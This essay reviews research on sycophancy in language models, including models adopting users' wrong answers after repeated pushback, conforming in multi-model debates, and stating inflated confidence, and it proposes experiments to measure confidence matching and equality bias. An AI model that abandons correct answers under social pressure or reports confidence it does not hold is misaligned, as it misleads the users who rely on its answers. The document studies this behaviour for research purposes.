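A model that is unsure should sometimes follow a user who disagrees, by the same rule that applies to the ideal observer. For example, a doctor who is 60 per cent sure of one of two diagnoses should switch if a colleague who is right 75 per cent of the time prefers the other, even if the colleague gives no reasons.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, separated cases in which a model abandoned an answer it could work out from cases in which it had no good answer to abandon. Eight recent models, with extended reasoning switched off, answered a question and then received three messages in which the user pushed another answer. For logic puzzles, the researchers checked how often each model solved the same puzzle in 12 other conversations, before the user pushed another answer. They counted a puzzle as solvable for a model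 that got it right at least 80 per cent of the time, and unsolvable for one that got it right at most 20 per cent of the time.

On the difficult puzzles, models ended up adopting the user's wrong answer in 3.5 per cent of conversations about puzzles they could solve and 35.5 per cent about puzzles they couldn't. When the researchers gave two of the models their maximum amount of reasoning, both solved almost all of these puzzles and neither adopted the user's wrong answer on any. On simple facts, the eight models adopted it only 1.3 per cent of the time.

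This is good evidence that much of what looks like sycophancy comes from not knowing the answer. Giving way also usually didn't make the models less accurate on the unsolvable puzzles, since they tended to be wrong already. But the researchers inferred uncertainty from errors. A model can be wrong nearly every time and still state 95 per cent confidence, and giving way so easily would then be inconsistent with that confidence.

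Repeated pushes are harder to justify as evidence than the first, from which the model learns what the user thinks. Of the cases in which a model had adopted the user's answer by the end, 84 per cent began after the first push and 16 per cent after the second or third, which added no new argument. Yang and colleagues liken giving way on puzzles to informational influence, and agreement about personal choices to normative influence. Models endorsed the user's plan in 77 per cent of those personal cases, but users know more than the model about their own lives, so some of that agreement could also be informational.

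Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, accept that a tutor may be right to defer, for example by following a teacher's notation or softening a correction so that a student doesn't give up. They count deference as a failure only if the tutor confirms or blurs a misconception that it should have corrected, and does so because the student pressed for agreement.

Even when a model is right to change its answer, it shouldn't be very sure of the new one. In the example of the two diagnoses, the colleague's choice has a chance of being right of

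0.4 × 0.75 / (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 0.67

The doctor should therefore move from "60 per cent sure it's the first" to "67 per cent sure it's the second". A model that went from 95 per cent confidence in one answer to 95 per cent in the other would have changed its confidence too much, unless the user was extremely reliable. Studies that record only the answers would not distinguish between these two replies.

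### What groups of models show

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) records the answers and confidence of models that discuss multiple-choice questions in groups. To separate conformity from changes that a model would have made on its own, it counts a case as strict conformity if the model kept its answer when it reflected alone but changed it after seeing only the other models' answers.

| What the model did | Cases | Stated confidence at the start | Token-based confidence at the start |
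|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidered | 1,923 | 96.4% | 84.5% |
| Conformed | 960 | 96.7% | 85.8% |
| Kept its answer | 1,687 | 97.4% | 88.6% |

I take the second measure, which the paper calls implicit confidence, to be based on token probabilities.

The differences between the groups are small. Models that kept their answers had started less than 3 points higher on this measure than those that conformed, while individual cases typically varied by about 20 points. Stated confidence was even less useful because it was nearly always close to the top of the scale. It averaged about 99 per cent across all first-round questions, while only 75 per cent of the answers were right. A group would therefore have had very little basis for choosing whom to follow by stated confidence.

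In *AKIBoards* (2025), three models predicted whether patients would develop acute kidney injury and then discussed their predictions. The first model began with high confidence although it missed almost every real case, and the other two were less sure. After the discussion, the first model expressed high confidence less often, and the other two were more confident. The models may have been matching each other's confidence, but they had also exchanged diagnoses, so the first model had good reason to become less sure when the others disagreed with it.

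*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) starts from the possibility that models will ignore each other's confidence or respond to it badly. It cites Bahrami and colleagues' work on human pairs, and describes training models to state calibrated confidence and to use their partners' confidence when revising an answer. This training could reduce equality bias if models have it, but it doesn't measure how they weighed confidence beforehand.

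None of these studies directly tests confidence matching or equality bias, and there may be no such test of language models yet.

### Two partners who differ only in confidence

Researchers could adapt the experiment by Friedemann and colleagues for a language model. Two simulated partners would be right equally often, but one would state 67 per cent confidence on average and the other 92 per cent. The model would first read a partner's answers and confidence ratings on 20 earlier questions. It would then answer a new question before seeing the partner's answer, so it would have no evidence from the partner about that question.

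The researchers could ask the same question twice, in separate conversations that differed only in the partner's earlier ratings. The model would remember nothing from the first conversation, so practice and fatigue couldn't affect the comparison. They would record four things each time:

- the confidence the model states
- the token probability of its answer
- how often it gives the same answer when they repeat the conversation
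- whether it asks for more evidence, at a small cost, before committing itself

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) combined the first three measures to study how models respond to different kinds of evidence. Adding the fourth would help separate a model's private confidence from its reporting habits.

| If the confident partner changes | Stated confidence | Token probability and repeated answers | Requests for evidence |
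|---|---|---|---|
| Only the report | Rises | No change | No change |
| Private confidence | Rises | Answer probably becomes more stable | Fall |
| Only the tendency to stick to an answer | May not change | Answer becomes more stable | May not change |

Stated confidence could also rise because language models tend to continue patterns in text. A model that has just read twenty ratings around 92 may produce another one regardless of who gave them. A control condition could present the same numbers as something else, such as humidity readings. If the model's confidence rises just as much, it is copying numbers rather than matching a partner. The partner could also state confidence in words while the model answers in numbers, so that the model has no numbers from the partner to copy.

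How the researchers ask for confidence matters too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) separates the rating from the answer by using a second prompt, which shows the model its previous answer and offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". But showing the model its own answer may make it more confident. That would raise ratings with both partners, and might leave too little room at the top of the scale to show a difference. Presenting the answer as a user's in half of the conversations would show whether the model was more confident because the answer was its own.

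The experiment would be more precise than its human version, because a model could answer 2,000 questions with each partner. If the model asked for evidence 40 per cent of the time, chance differences between the partners would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a person. However, all 4,000 conversations would be evidence about only that model.

To test equality bias, the researchers would vary the partners' accuracy instead of their confidence. Suppose the questions have two options and the model answers 75 per cent of them correctly. One partner answers 90 per cent correctly and the other 60 per cent, and their errors are independent. When the model and a partner disagree, the better partner is right 75 per cent of the time and the weaker one 33 per cent. If the model has seen everyone's record and both sides state the same confidence, it should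 always follow the better partner and never the weaker one. A model with equality bias would follow each partner nearly half the time.

### Comparing models before and after preference training

If a preference-trained model followed the confident partner, preference training might not be the cause. The model might have learned this from ordinary text, since people in written conversations often echo each other's tone. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that preference training may make models too deferential, and propose running their experiment on models without it.

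*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions were less well calibrated, and the chat format was not the main reason. But instruction training usually combines training on example answers with training on preferences, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

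A better comparison would use three versions of a model from the same developer: the base model, the version trained on example answers, and the final version with preference training. Base models often don't respond properly to a chat prompt, so all three should get the same plain transcript, with a few completed examples to show the format. If the base model shifts towards the 92 per cent partner as much as the final version does, preference training probably didn't create the tendency. If the shift first appears in the final version, preference training is a likely cause, though developers often change other things at the same stage.

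Researchers could remove that doubt by training two copies of the same model themselves. Both would train on the same questions, one with an ordinary reward model, which penalizes hedging, and the other with that penalty removed. If only the first copy stated more confidence with the confident partner, the penalty would be the cause. If both did, the cause would be something else, perhaps raters' preference for answers that agree with them.
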